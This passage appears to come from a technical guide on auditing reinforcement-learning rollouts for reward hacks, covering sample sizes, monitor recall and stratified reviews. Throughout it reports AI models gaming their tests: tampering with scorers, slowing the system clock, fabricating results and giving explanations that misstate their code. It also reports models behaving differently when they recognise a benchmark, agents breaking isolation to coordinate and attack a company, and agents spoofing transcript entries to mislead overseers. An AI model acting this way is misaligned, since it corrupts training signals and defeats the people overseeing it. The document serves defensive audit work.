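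Random selection can't make up for a shortage of tasks. If all 100,000 rollouts came from 50 tasks, 600 random reviews would include about 12 from each. The reviews would describe that week's rollouts as well as before, but as evidence about new tasks they would be equivalent to only about 88 independent reviews at r = 0.53.

In a small test of AI code review, one version of the reviewing system made 178 claims about eight cases, and none was found to be wrong. The rule of three would put the error rate below about 2%, but Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, declines to use that figure as an upper limit because the rule assumes independent trials. If the claims about each case were all right or all wrong together, the 178 claims would count as only eight independent trials, and the exact 95% limit would be 31%.

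### When to audit the task

Fixing a gap in a task's test suite keeps that gap from affecting the grading of every later attempt at the task. A team that wants to fix test suites may therefore do better to review tasks than rollouts.

Rajan audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in Python projects. A model tried to write patches that passed each task's tests without fixing the bug, and a task counted as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, and succeeded on 32% when it could not see part of the reference fix. In a larger collection, *Terminal Wrench* (2026) confirmed 331 hackable tasks among 1,860, after more than 40,000 attempts by agents told to look for exploits.

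These rates show what the tests allow when a model is trying to break them. A model in training may never try, so the rates can't be used to estimate a hack share. On DeepSWE, an attacking model found a hack on nine of 112 tasks (8%), while 0.9% of the passing patches that Rajan checked from leading models were wrong. Hacking also depends on how hard the task is. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played three puzzle games with known exploits at five levels of difficulty, and most models hacked more often as the games got harder. An exploit that a model ignores on easy tasks may therefore matter when developers introduce harder tasks.

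The choice between reviewing tasks and reviewing rollouts depends partly on how long a task review takes. Repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2 took 404 engineer-hours, or about 33 minutes for every task in the benchmark. At that rate, 100 hours would cover about 180 tasks, compared with 600 rollouts. Reviewing tasks would find more faults if the share of tasks with a hole were more than about 3.3 times the hack share. On DeepSWE, the share of tasks with a hole is about nine times the hack share, so 180 task reviews would find about 14 holes, while 600 rollout reviews would find about five hacks.

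That comparison assumes that reviewers notice every fault, which is clearly too generous for tasks. After the repair of SWE-bench Pro V2, Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of its tasks, once without seeing the tests and once with them. The model found hacks on 23 of the 100 tasks. Automated attacks are also cheap. The execution checks for the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks cost $14.36 in model fees. It makes sense to attack tasks automatically first and have people judge the patches that get through.

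The rollout is still the right unit when the team wants to estimate the hack share. It is also better when the verifier is a judging model that one trick can fool on any task, since reviewing tasks one by one would not reveal the trick. The team can also combine the two approaches. When a random review finds a hack, the reviewer can read the other accepted rollouts for that task to see what the tests let through. Those extra reviews help with the repair, but the team should leave them out of its estimate of the hack share because it chose them after finding a hack.

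### Hacks that reviewers miss

A reviewer's *sensitivity*, s, is the probability of recognising a hack in a rollout that contains one. If the hack share is p, a random review finds a hack with probability ps, so a 95% detection probability requires about 3/(ps) reviews. At a hack share of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 0.6, that is about 1,000 reviews, or 167 hours at ten minutes each. With 600 reviews, the detection probability is about 84%. If those 600 reviews find no hacks, the upper limit on the hack share is about 0.83%.

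Veterinarians solve the same problem when they certify that a shipment of live animals is free of a disease. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for such surveys, and all of them allow for tests that miss some infected animals.

For hacks, an average sensitivity can be misleading. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.6 might catch 60% of every kind of hack, or might catch some kinds every time and always miss the others. The detection probability is the same in both cases, but in the second case, more reviews by the same person won't reveal the kinds they can't recognise. A different reviewer might find those hacks, or running the code on new inputs might expose them.

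Whether the reviewer's misses are independent also matters when auditing whole groups. Suppose r is 0.53 and every affected group contains the same number of hacks (just under five). If the misses are independent, the reviewer is unlikely to overlook every hack in a group, and the detection probability stays at about 47%. If the misses come from misunderstanding the task, so that a reviewer who misses one hack in a group misses them all, the detection probability falls to about 32%.

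Auditors are also limited by time. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a test of hack detection built from the work of AI research agents. Half its transcripts are longer than a million characters, which would take a person about 12 hours to read at an ordinary pace. The median transcript has 264 commands, and the median number of hacking commands is one. A reviewer with ten minutes can only sample such a transcript, and will miss many hacks by not reaching them.

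### Reports that turn out to be wrong

*Specificity* is the probability that a reviewer correctly passes an honest rollout. At a hack share of 0.5%, 600 random reviews include on average three hacks and 597 honest rollouts. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 99%, reviewers report on average 1.8 of the hacks and about six honest rollouts, so only about 23% of their reports are correct. Perfect sensitivity would raise this to just 33%. If the week contained no hacks, the same reviewers would still have a 99.8% chance of reporting at least one.

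One possible response is to tolerate a certain number of reports, as programmes to eliminate tapeworm disease do because their blood tests give false positives. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* reports that a survey of 500 people for tapeworm infection can support a claim that prevalence is below 1% with up to 14 positive tests. The limit depends on the test's specificity, and a wrong estimate of specificity can mislead in either direction. If officials think the test gives more false positives than it does, they will dismiss real infections and may wrongly declare a region free of disease.

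This doesn't work for the example's audit. The team could allow at most three reports if it wanted a verifier with a hack share of 0.5% to pass no more than 5% of the time, but a verifier with no hacks would then pass only 15% of the time. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* used a method on animals in the Netherlands that includes a rule for such cases. The method calculates how well the results fit a prevalence above a chosen level and how well they fit one below it. If they fit both, the sample is too small to decide.

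Second reviews are a much better solution, because there are so few reports to check. If another reviewer with the same error rates independently reread all the reports and the team kept only those that both reviewers made, about 95% would be real. But the combined sensitivity would fall to 0.36, and a 95% detection probability would take about 1,660 first reviews. It's better to make the second review more thorough than the first. Spending an hour on each of eight reports adds only eight hours to an audit of 100. That leaves enough time to run the code and compare it with a reference solution. (Statistical methods can also correct an estimated rate for known error rates, but they can't tell engineers which reports are real.)

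Rajan's own study needed such a check. Its first version, from June 2026, reported that 14 of the 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (28.6%) were hackable. Comparing the supposed exploits with the reference fixes showed that on three of those tasks the only passing patches were the correct fix itself, which reduced the figure to 22.4%. Such matches can occur because the shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the right one. The problem was worse when the attacking model had not seen the reference fix, as 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" then matched the reference.

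A careless second review can also dismiss a real hack. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. The model cheated at a substantial rate in only two of the environments. After skimming the rollouts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice relied on the model's explanations and concluded that the grader had bugs. A closer look showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the model's explanations differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. The post describes its results as very tentative, but the mistake is easy to repeat. Anyone who checks a report of a hack should compare the model's explanation with the code it ran.

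### Testing reviewers with planted hacks

Agreement between reviewers can't replace measuring sensitivity. Xin distrusted even perfect agreement between two annotators on 200 answers, because some answers required judgment.

To measure sensitivity, the team needs rollouts it already knows are hacks. It can mix these unmarked into the reviewers' queue and count how many they report, then remove them before estimating the hack share. If reviewers find 18 of 30 planted hacks, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, with an exact 95% interval from 41% to 77%. Detecting a hack share of 0.5% could then take anywhere from about 780 to 1,480 reviews.

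A precise estimate takes many more planted cases. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which plans a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, calculates that measuring a sensitivity of 70% to within five points takes 323 to 353 known infections, depending on the method. At 30 planted hacks a week, the team would need about 12 weeks to collect that many results, and the reviewers or the model's exploits might change in the meantime. Measuring a specificity of 99.5% to within half a point would take up to 1,226 animals known to be healthy. The team doesn't have to plant honest rollouts, because nearly all the rollouts in the queue are honest. If reviewers audit 600 rollouts from the queue and second reviews refute six of their reports, the false-alarm rate is about 1%.

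Li and colleagues planted most of the hacks in HackBench. A language model inserted hacking commands into the transcript of an honest run, then changed the later outputs that those commands would have affected. Two other models checked each transcript, and people settled the models' disagreements. The set has 128 transcripts with planted hacks and 41 with natural ones. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight models at finding the hacking commands, found 73% of them on average, and 70% of the commands it reported were correct. Every transcript in the set contains a hack, and a reviewer may need to spot only one command to report a transcript, so these figures aren't sensitivity and specificity for whole rollouts.

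The natural hacks that Li and colleagues first collected covered only a few types, such as made-up results and selective reporting of random seeds. They planted hacks to cover more types, but could plant only those they had thought of. A high score on planted hacks is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch an exploit nobody has seen before. Planted hacks can also be too obvious. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* distinguishes hacks that tamper with the mechanics of a test, which tend to leave recognisable patterns, from hacks that satisfy the wording of a task but miss its purpose, which are harder to spot. The first kind is much easier to insert into a finished transcript. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the style of inserted commands, or become more alert when planted cases make hacks seem common. Planted hacks can also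 be too hard to spot, and HackBench's are deliberately covert.

Hacks that models commit themselves would be more realistic. A developer can build environments with a known exploit, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does, and record when the model uses it. This may not work for long with the newest models, because a model that recognises the test may hack less often in it than in training, or in different ways. In one of peralice's environments, adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of rollouts to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%.

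The team could also reuse hacks from its own earlier audits, but reviewers have already caught those once, so they are probably easier to catch than average. Hacks found by running the code don't have this bias. For example, Rajan's comparison with the reference fixes turned up wrong patches whether or not they looked suspicious to a reader. Planting patches like these would give a fairer test of what reviewers miss when they only read.

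## Signals for choosing which rollouts to review

Even reviewers who recognise every hack will find only about three in 600 random rollouts. To find more in the same 100 hours, the team needs a signal that it can compute for every accepted rollout and that tends to be higher for hacks. The main candidates are unusual reward, verifier uncertainty, disagreement between verifiers, and a suspicion score from a model that reads transcripts.

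### Lift and recall

A signal's *recall* is the fraction of all hacks that it flags. Its *lift* is the hack share among the flagged rollouts divided by the overall hack share. The example's warning signal flags 300 of the 500 hacks, so its recall is 60%. The hack share in the flagged group is 6%, compared with 0.5% overall, so its lift is 12. The size of the flagged group connects the two:

lift = recall / fraction of rollouts flagged,

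which here is 0.6 / 0.05. A signal that flags 5% of rollouts can't have a lift above 20, and one that flags everything has perfect recall and a lift of 1.

With 600 reviews, the team can read only about an eighth of the 5,000 flagged rollouts, so lift determines how many hacks it finds. Recall determines how many hacks targeted reviews can't reach, which here is the 200 unflagged ones. Missing them matters little if they use the same exploits as the flagged hacks, because one repair stops both, but targeted reviews won't reveal an exploit that the signal never flags.

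Many studies report only a hit rate, the share of flagged rollouts that turn out to be real failures. A 6% hit rate is twelve times better than random sampling if 0.5% of all rollouts are failures, but no better than random if 6% are. Calculating lift or recall also requires labels for unflagged rollouts, which few researchers have. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), earlier work inferred hacking from held-out tests, probes or anecdotes because the true reward of an individual rollout was unavailable.

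### High reward and sudden gains

An exploit can earn more than honest work could. A program that tampers with the timer, for example, may appear to run faster than the hardware allows. But many verifiers only pass or fail an answer, and then every accepted rollout has the same reward. The team has to look for changes instead, such as a task that the model always failed and now passes, or a set of tasks whose pass rate jumps between two checkpoints. (The number of passes within a group is another possible signal, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, use mainly because training reinforces a hack most when few other attempts pass.)

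When the research organisation METR collected examples of reward hacking, it searched for anomalous scores and listed this among the methods that worked. It doesn't say how many anomalous runs it checked or how many were hacks. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report a hit rate for rollouts chosen by their reward, so a team would have to measure for itself how much this signal improves on random selection.

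Honest learning also produces sudden gains in reward, which lowers the lift over random sampling from reviewing rollouts where reward jumps. A jump is more useful to a reviewer who knows what the task allows, such as the fastest possible running time. Without that knowledge, the impossibility result of Moya and colleagues applies, and rising reward can hide a growing share of hacks.

This signal misses exploits that were present from the start of the run or spread slowly. It also misses hacks on tasks the model could already solve, where a shortcut replaces a correct method and the reward stays the same.

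One version of the signal, a pass on an impossible task, has almost no false alarms because any such pass is a hack. In ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents worked out how the benchmark generated its secret strings. The scorer checked only the string, so the agents could have passed every impossible task.

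A team could plant a few impossible tasks, but it should keep them out of the training update because the only behaviour they could reward is hacking. The team would also see only the exploits that the model tries when it cannot succeed honestly, which may differ from those it uses on other tasks.

### Verifier uncertainty

Unlike a test suite, a judging model can give a probability that an answer is correct. The judge is *calibrated* if these probabilities match how often the answers are correct, so that, for example, 94% of the answers it rates at 94% are correct. If the judge is calibrated, an accepted answer to which it gives probability q is a hack with probability 1 − q, and the sum of 1 − q over a set of rollouts is the expected number of hacks in the set. A group of 5,000 rollouts with an average probability of 94% would contain about 300 hacks, like the flagged group in the example.

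Targeting can work without full calibration. If a judge's probabilities that rollouts are honest are all too high but in the right order, reviewing the lowest ones first still selects the same rollouts, although the team will expect too few hacks. Scores that hardly vary are a bigger problem. METR asked several models to rate transcripts for reward hacking from 0 to 10 and found that they rarely used the numbers in between. If most of the hacks a model misses score exactly 0, along with thousands of honest rollouts, the team can't use the scores to choose which of those rollouts to review.

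Reviewing the most uncertain cases first also misses a monitor's confident errors, because they come last in the queue. In one of METR's runs, an agent asked to speed up some code replaced the system clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real running time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and attributed the improvement to valid optimisations.

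Training probably increases the share of hacks that the judge accepts consistently. If a judge accepts one kind of wrong answer 60% of the time and another 99% of the time, the second earns more reward, so the model learns to produce it.

Some methods put formal guarantees on confidence scores. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) mentions one by Jung and colleagues (2025), which uses a single model's confidence to decide which cases to pass to people. Such guarantees generally depend on labelled cases that resemble the new ones, but a model in training keeps changing what it produces. No published study seems to report how many hacks people found among accepted rollouts chosen for review because the verifier was uncertain about them.

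### Disagreement between verifiers

If two verifiers disagree about whether to accept a rollout, one of them is wrong. A team can run a second verifier on the accepted rollouts and review those it rejects. When both verifiers run the code, the reported hit rates for this signal are 48% in Zhang's experiment with a larger set of tests and 36% (60 of 169 patches, as judged by one model) in Rajan's comparison with reference fixes.

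Neither figure gives a reliable lift. Rajan's 60 wrong patches are 6.9% of the 873 that passed their tests, and dividing 36% by 6.9% gives 5.2. This equals 873 divided by 169 because the calculation counts the other 704 patches as correct, even though the comparison had only failed to show a difference for them. If some of them were also wrong, the true lift would be lower.

The second verifier's mistakes matter as much as the first one's. The rule-based mathematics verifiers that Huang and colleagues tested rejected about 14% of correct answers. If one of them were the second verifier in the example, it would flag about 13,900 correct rollouts. Even if it also rejected all 500 hacks, only 3.5% of the flagged rollouts would be hacks, a lift of about 7.

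Reviewing rollouts on which verifiers disagree won't catch a hack that they all accept. How often they all accept one depends on how strongly their misses are correlated. Suppose two verifiers each miss 10% of hacks. If their misses are independent, the second will reject 90% of the hacks that the first accepted, so disagreement has a recall of 90% on those hacks. If their misses have a correlation of φ, the second also misses a fraction 0.1 + 0.9φ of them. Recall falls to 55% at φ = 0.39 and to zero at φ = 1, and adding more verifiers that miss the same hacks doesn't raise it.

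The 0.39 is the average correlation Kohli measured between the errors of nine language models from seven families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, by the same formula that gives the effective sample size for related rollouts. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

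Kohli's counts also give a lift for disagreement. All nine judges chose the same label on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. The majority vote was wrong on 280 items in total, so the 681 items on which the judges split contained the other 251 errors. Disagreement caught 90% of the errors but flagged 68% of the items, so its lift was only 1.3. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, and easier material would probably have produced fewer splits and a higher lift.

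All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they disagreed on 22 of these because there were two wrong labels to choose from. Verifiers that only accept or reject can give only one wrong answer per item, so whenever they all miss a hack, they agree.

Using models from different companies has limited benefit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. A second verifier that uses different evidence, such as the program's behaviour on new inputs, is more promising.

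### Flags from a model that reads transcripts

A model that reads the whole transcript can detect behavior that a verifier never checks, such as an agent editing the scoring script or writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. Researchers have measured this signal much more carefully than the other three, largely because of MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset that METR released in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks.

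METR collected the reward hacks by searching its existing runs for anomalous scores and keywords such as "exploit" and "hack", and by using models to classify transcripts. People reviewed every candidate before METR included it, which left 103 unprompted reward hacks. Another 1,505 runs come from instructing a model to sabotage its work or otherwise underperform, then having a second model edit the instruction out of the first model's reasoning. For comparison, reviewers confirmed that 1,014 runs were benign, and METR presumed that another 8,229 were.

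METR estimates that 6% of the presumed benign runs have the wrong label. That would be about 490 runs, nearly three times the roughly 170 unprompted examples it found of any labelled behaviour. Many of the 490 may involve minor behaviour, such as brute-forcing an answer, but the estimate suggests that searching by scores, keywords and models can miss more than it finds.

To test monitors, METR split each transcript into chunks, repeated the opening messages in every chunk to show the monitor the task, and asked the monitor for a suspicion score and a reason. The best monitor, GPT-5, had a 96% chance of rating a random reward hack above a random benign run. METR judged that its staff could handle a *false-positive rate* of about 5%, or one benign run flagged in 20. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacks. With only 103 hacks, this figure could easily be off by six or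 seven points either way.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) repeated the test with GPT-5 and several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking. In one case that every model flagged, OpenAI's o3 had found that it shared a code library with the grader and edited the scoring function so that every submission passed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable.

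### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose "nearly all" means 98%, and a team runs such a monitor on the example's 100,000 rollouts. It flags 490 of the 500 hacks and 4,975 (5%) of the 99,500 honest rollouts. Only about 9% of the 5,465 flagged rollouts are hacks.

MALT's reviewed transcripts contain 103 hacks and 1,014 benign runs. At the same accuracy, about two-thirds of the monitor's flags would be correct there, because hacks are 18 times as common as in the example. For half the flags in the example to be hacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.5%.

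Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors don't yet seem feasible where it is important to catch nearly every case, because they raise too many false alarms. Reviewing all 5,465 flags at ten minutes each would take 911 hours. But the team in the example doesn't need to review them all if it only wants examples to repair its verifier. If it reads 600 of the flagged rollouts at random, it will find about 54 hacks (9%), 18 times as many as in 600 drawn at random from all rollouts.

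A monitor's hit rate depends on how common failures are in the material it checks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) used model judges to look for agents that oversold their success in thousands of real coding sessions. Severe cases made up 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset and 0.1% in the traffic of Transluce, the research group that ran the study. A monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would have a hit rate of 26% on the first set and 2% on the second. Repairing a verifier also lowers the hit rate, because hacks become rarer while the false alarms remain, so a falling hit rate can mean that the repair worked.

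### Whether recall carries over to new hacks

MALT contains only hacks that METR found, and METR found some of them with the help of models. Hacks that models tend to miss were less likely to enter the dataset, so the measured recall is probably too high. In an earlier evaluation, METR's monitors failed to flag a few obvious hacks that staff found by other means.

MALT's reward hacks are also mostly attempts to get around the rules of a task, whether or not the attempt succeeded. An honest mistake that happens to pass the tests contains little for a cheating monitor to detect. For example, Zhang's model judges did little better than guessing on programs by strong models, with scores of 0.59 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. If their suspicion ratings follow normal distributions, that corresponds to a recall of about 10% at a 5% false-positive rate, or a lift of 2. In a week with equal numbers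 of deliberate and accidental hacks, recall could then be 98% for the deliberate hacks, 10% for the accidental ones and 54% overall.

Results on Terminal Wrench, the collection of hackable tasks, show how much recall can depend on what the agent writes. Its creators told agents to look for exploits, then tested model judges on three versions of the transcripts. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that the judges' recall at a 5% false-positive rate was 82% when they could see the instruction to hack, 62% when another model had removed the instruction and rewritten explicit references to hacking, and 44% when only the agent's actions and their results remained. The table applies these figures, and those from MALT, to the example's week.

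| Monitor test | Recall | Hacks flagged | All rollouts flagged | Hit rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALT, newer models (assumed 98%) | 98% | 490 | 5,465 | 9.0% | 18 |
| MALT, METR's best in 2025 | 87% | 435 | 5,410 | 8.0% | 16 |
| Terminal Wrench, instruction removed | 62% | 310 | 5,285 | 5.9% | 12 |
| Terminal Wrench, agent's words removed | 44% | 220 | 5,195 | 4.2% | 8 |

Recall falls by more than half from the first row to the last, but the number of flagged rollouts falls by only 5%, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. A team that tracked only the number of flags would hardly notice that its monitor had started to miss most hacks.

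METR found that hiding the agent's reasoning had little effect on detecting reward hacks, which seems to conflict with the Terminal Wrench results. But METR could test this on only a few hacks with visible reasoning. The Terminal Wrench agents were told to hack, so they had more reason to talk about it, and the judges may have relied on that. Agents in an ordinary training run have no such instruction, and a model whose reasoning doesn't mention an exploit may be closer to the 44% case.

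Belenky and colleagues also trained a detector with about 14 million parameters on the Terminal Wrench transcripts, and it runs on a laptop. On tasks it had not seen in training, it caught 83% of the hacks at a 5% false-positive rate, compared with 71% for a model judge with the same information. They put the detector's cost at roughly a millionth of a dollar per transcript, and the judge's at about a cent. The judge would still cost only about $1,000 for the example's 100,000 rollouts, if each were about 10,000 tokens long.

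The lightweight detector depends even more on the agent's words. Its recall fell to 9% when Belenky and colleagues removed those words, and a version trained without them caught 23% of hacks. That version did best on hacks in which the agent searched for the verifier's files or for secrets. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of commands for listing, reading and searching files, which honest agents also use routinely.

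The way researchers produce their test cases can change the result just as much. Davies (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, measured miss rates from 0.5% to 23% for one former OpenAI monitor, depending on how the test transcripts were made and how far they had been optimised to evade detection. A recall figure therefore describes a monitor's performance on a particular set of hacks, and may not hold for a new exploit.

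### When nobody can read everything

The incident that began with ExploitGym shows why teams need automatic screening despite these problems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, and about 1,200 of them used a shared message board. Many aimed to fool the benchmark's scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, partly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

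The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. A person reading at an ordinary pace needs roughly 50 hours for a million tokens, so even 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators instead had GPT-5.6 Sol agents search the material and select short passages for human review. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

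Wijk and colleagues report that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they expect that others remain. GPT-5.6 Sol often took the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the passages it selected too charitable. It could also have misled the investigators deliberately, since copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have caught any. They believe that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

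A targeted audit carries a similar risk even if people make every final decision. Reviewers who read only the passages a model selected will tend to interpret the rollout as the model did. Reading some flagged rollouts in full, before looking at the model's explanation, would show how often the selected passages leave out something important.

The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, because they believed the scorer would read the transcript. About 7% of transcripts contained at least one such false entry. In one test, the transcript showed a command to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests like this one, but could not rule out subtler cases. Comparing several monitors would not reveal the problem, because they would all read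 the same false transcript. Records that the agent cannot alter, such as logs kept outside its container, might reveal it.

The investigation also shows how to check a signal's recall. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts with a simple text search for the message board's address. To find out how many of the agents involved this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. This check was possible because the board held a separate record of what the agents had done. Hacks in a training run usually leave no such record, so the team can learn what its signal misses only by reviewing some unflagged rollouts.

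## Dividing a fixed budget between targeted and random reviews

Every review of an unflagged rollout leaves one fewer for the flagged group, where hacks are about 28 times as common. How the team should divide its 600 reviews depends on whether it mainly wants to find hacks or measure the hack share.

*Stratified sampling* allows both. Before the audit, the team sorts the rollouts into groups, or strata, and randomly samples each at its own rate. The draw has to be random within the flagged group too, because the most suspicious flagged rollouts aren't typical of the rest. To estimate the overall hack share, the team multiplies the hack share found in each stratum by that stratum's fraction of all rollouts and adds the results.

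| Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Hacks found on average | Chance of finding any unflagged hack | Standard error of the hack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 30 | about 570 (600 drawn at random from all rollouts) | 3 | 70% | 0.29 points |
| 129 | 471 | 9 | 63% | 0.23 points |
| 300 | 300 | 19 | 47% | 0.26 points |
| 360 | 240 | 22 | 40% | 0.29 points |
| 540 | 60 | 33 | 12% | 0.56 points |
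| 600 | 0 | 36 | 0% | no estimate |

A fully targeted audit would find the same 36 hacks on average whether the unflagged rollouts contained no hacks or 20,000.

With 360 flagged and 240 unflagged reviews, the estimate is as precise as with 600 random ones, and reviewers find seven times as many hacks. However, their chance of seeing an unflagged hack falls from 70% to 40%. Shifting more reviews to flagged rollouts quickly reduces precision. With only 60 unflagged reviews, reviewers find no unflagged hack in 88% of audits, and the estimated overall share of hacks is then about 0.3%. If they find one, it counts for nearly 1,600 rollouts, and the estimate jumps to about 1.9%.

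### Neyman allocation

The second row of the table is the most precise division possible. It follows a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. Let W be a stratum's fraction of all rollouts, S the standard deviation of the verdicts inside it (counting a hack as 1 and a correct rollout as 0), and n the number of reviews it gets. The variance of the estimated hack share is then

W₁²S₁²/n₁ + W₂²S₂²/n₂,

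apart from a small correction for sampling without replacement. One more review in a stratum lowers that stratum's term by about W²S²/n². If the reduction is larger in one stratum than in the other, moving a review there improves the estimate. At the best division the two reductions are equal, so WS/n is the same in both strata, and each stratum's reviews are proportional to its size times its standard deviation.

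For yes-or-no verdicts with a hack share of p, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.237 for the flagged stratum and 0.046 for the unflagged one. Multiplying S by stratum size gives about 1,187 for the 5,000 flagged rollouts and 4,354 for the 95,000 unflagged ones. Dividing the reviews in that proportion puts 129 (21%) in the flagged stratum and 471 (79%) in the unflagged one. This lowers the standard error from 0.29 to 0.23 percentage points, a reduction that would take about 970 reviews if all were chosen at random.

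Most reviews go to the unflagged stratum, where hacks are rarest, because it is so large that a small error in its estimated rate changes the estimated total by many hacks. A flagged rollout is still more likely to be reviewed, with a 2.6% chance compared with 0.5% for an unflagged one. The hack share is 28 times higher among flagged rollouts, but their chance of review is only about five times higher because S is close to the square root of p when p is small.

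An even split needs no formula, and here it does fairly well, with a standard error of 0.26 points, but it can do worse than ignoring the strata. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with an even split, 2.46 with reviews proportional to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. A simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so the even split put many reviews in groups that hardly affected the overall accuracy.

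Neyman allocation barely beat proportional allocation in that test, and proportional allocation requires the auditor to know only the group sizes. Choi and colleagues also show that proportional allocation gives the best worst-case guarantee their method can offer without any assumption about error rates. In the running example, though, it would mean 30 flagged and 570 unflagged reviews and a standard error of 0.28 points, hardly better than ignoring the flags.

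### The random floor and the two-wave rule

Neyman's formula requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the hack share that the audit is supposed to measure. One solution is to estimate the standard deviations with a small pilot audit. Choi and colleagues review ten outputs from each stratum and use the resulting estimates to divide the remaining reviews. They add half a success and half a failure to each stratum's pilot counts. Otherwise, a stratum with ten correct outputs would have an estimated standard deviation of zero, and the formula would assign it no further reviews.

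Ten pilot reviews are too few when hacks are rare. In the example, a pilot that size would find no hack in either stratum about 53% of the time. The adjusted estimates for the two strata would then be equal, so the formula would divide the remaining reviews roughly in proportion to stratum size, and the team would gain almost nothing from the flags.

A *random floor* protects against a misleading pilot by giving every accepted rollout a minimum audit probability, however harmless it looks. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, combine a floor with Neyman's rule. The audit probability for a rollout with characteristics v is

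φ(v) = min{1, max{φ_min, λσ(v)}},

where σ(v) is the standard deviation among rollouts with those characteristics, φ_min is the floor, and λ is a number chosen to use up the budget. The probability is proportional to σ unless that would put it below the floor or above 1.

If a pilot wrongly suggests that the unflagged stratum has no hacks, a 0.25% floor on audit probability would still give that stratum about 238 reviews and leave 362 for the flagged stratum. This split is nearly identical to the table's fourth row, so the estimate would still be about as precise as one from a random audit. The floor also limits how much any one discovered hack can affect the estimate, because a rollout audited with probability 0.25% counts as 400 rollouts.

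Ameur and colleagues estimate how often AI agents succeed at their tasks, using a model to judge every attempt and people to check some of them. They assign each attempt to one of two waves before the audit begins. People review a random sample from the first wave. The auditor uses the results to estimate σ for each group, then applies the rule above to set the audit probabilities for the second wave.

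In their simulations, this gained very little. Auditing every attempt with the same probability gave a variance 7.7% above that of an ideal audit designed with every σ known in advance. The two-wave rule's variance was 7.6% above the ideal with 20,000 attempts, 3.8% with 100,000 and 1.8% with 500,000. On a separate benchmark with four simulated agents, the average error in the success rate was 2.1 percentage points with an uncertainty-based audit and 2.3 with a uniform one.

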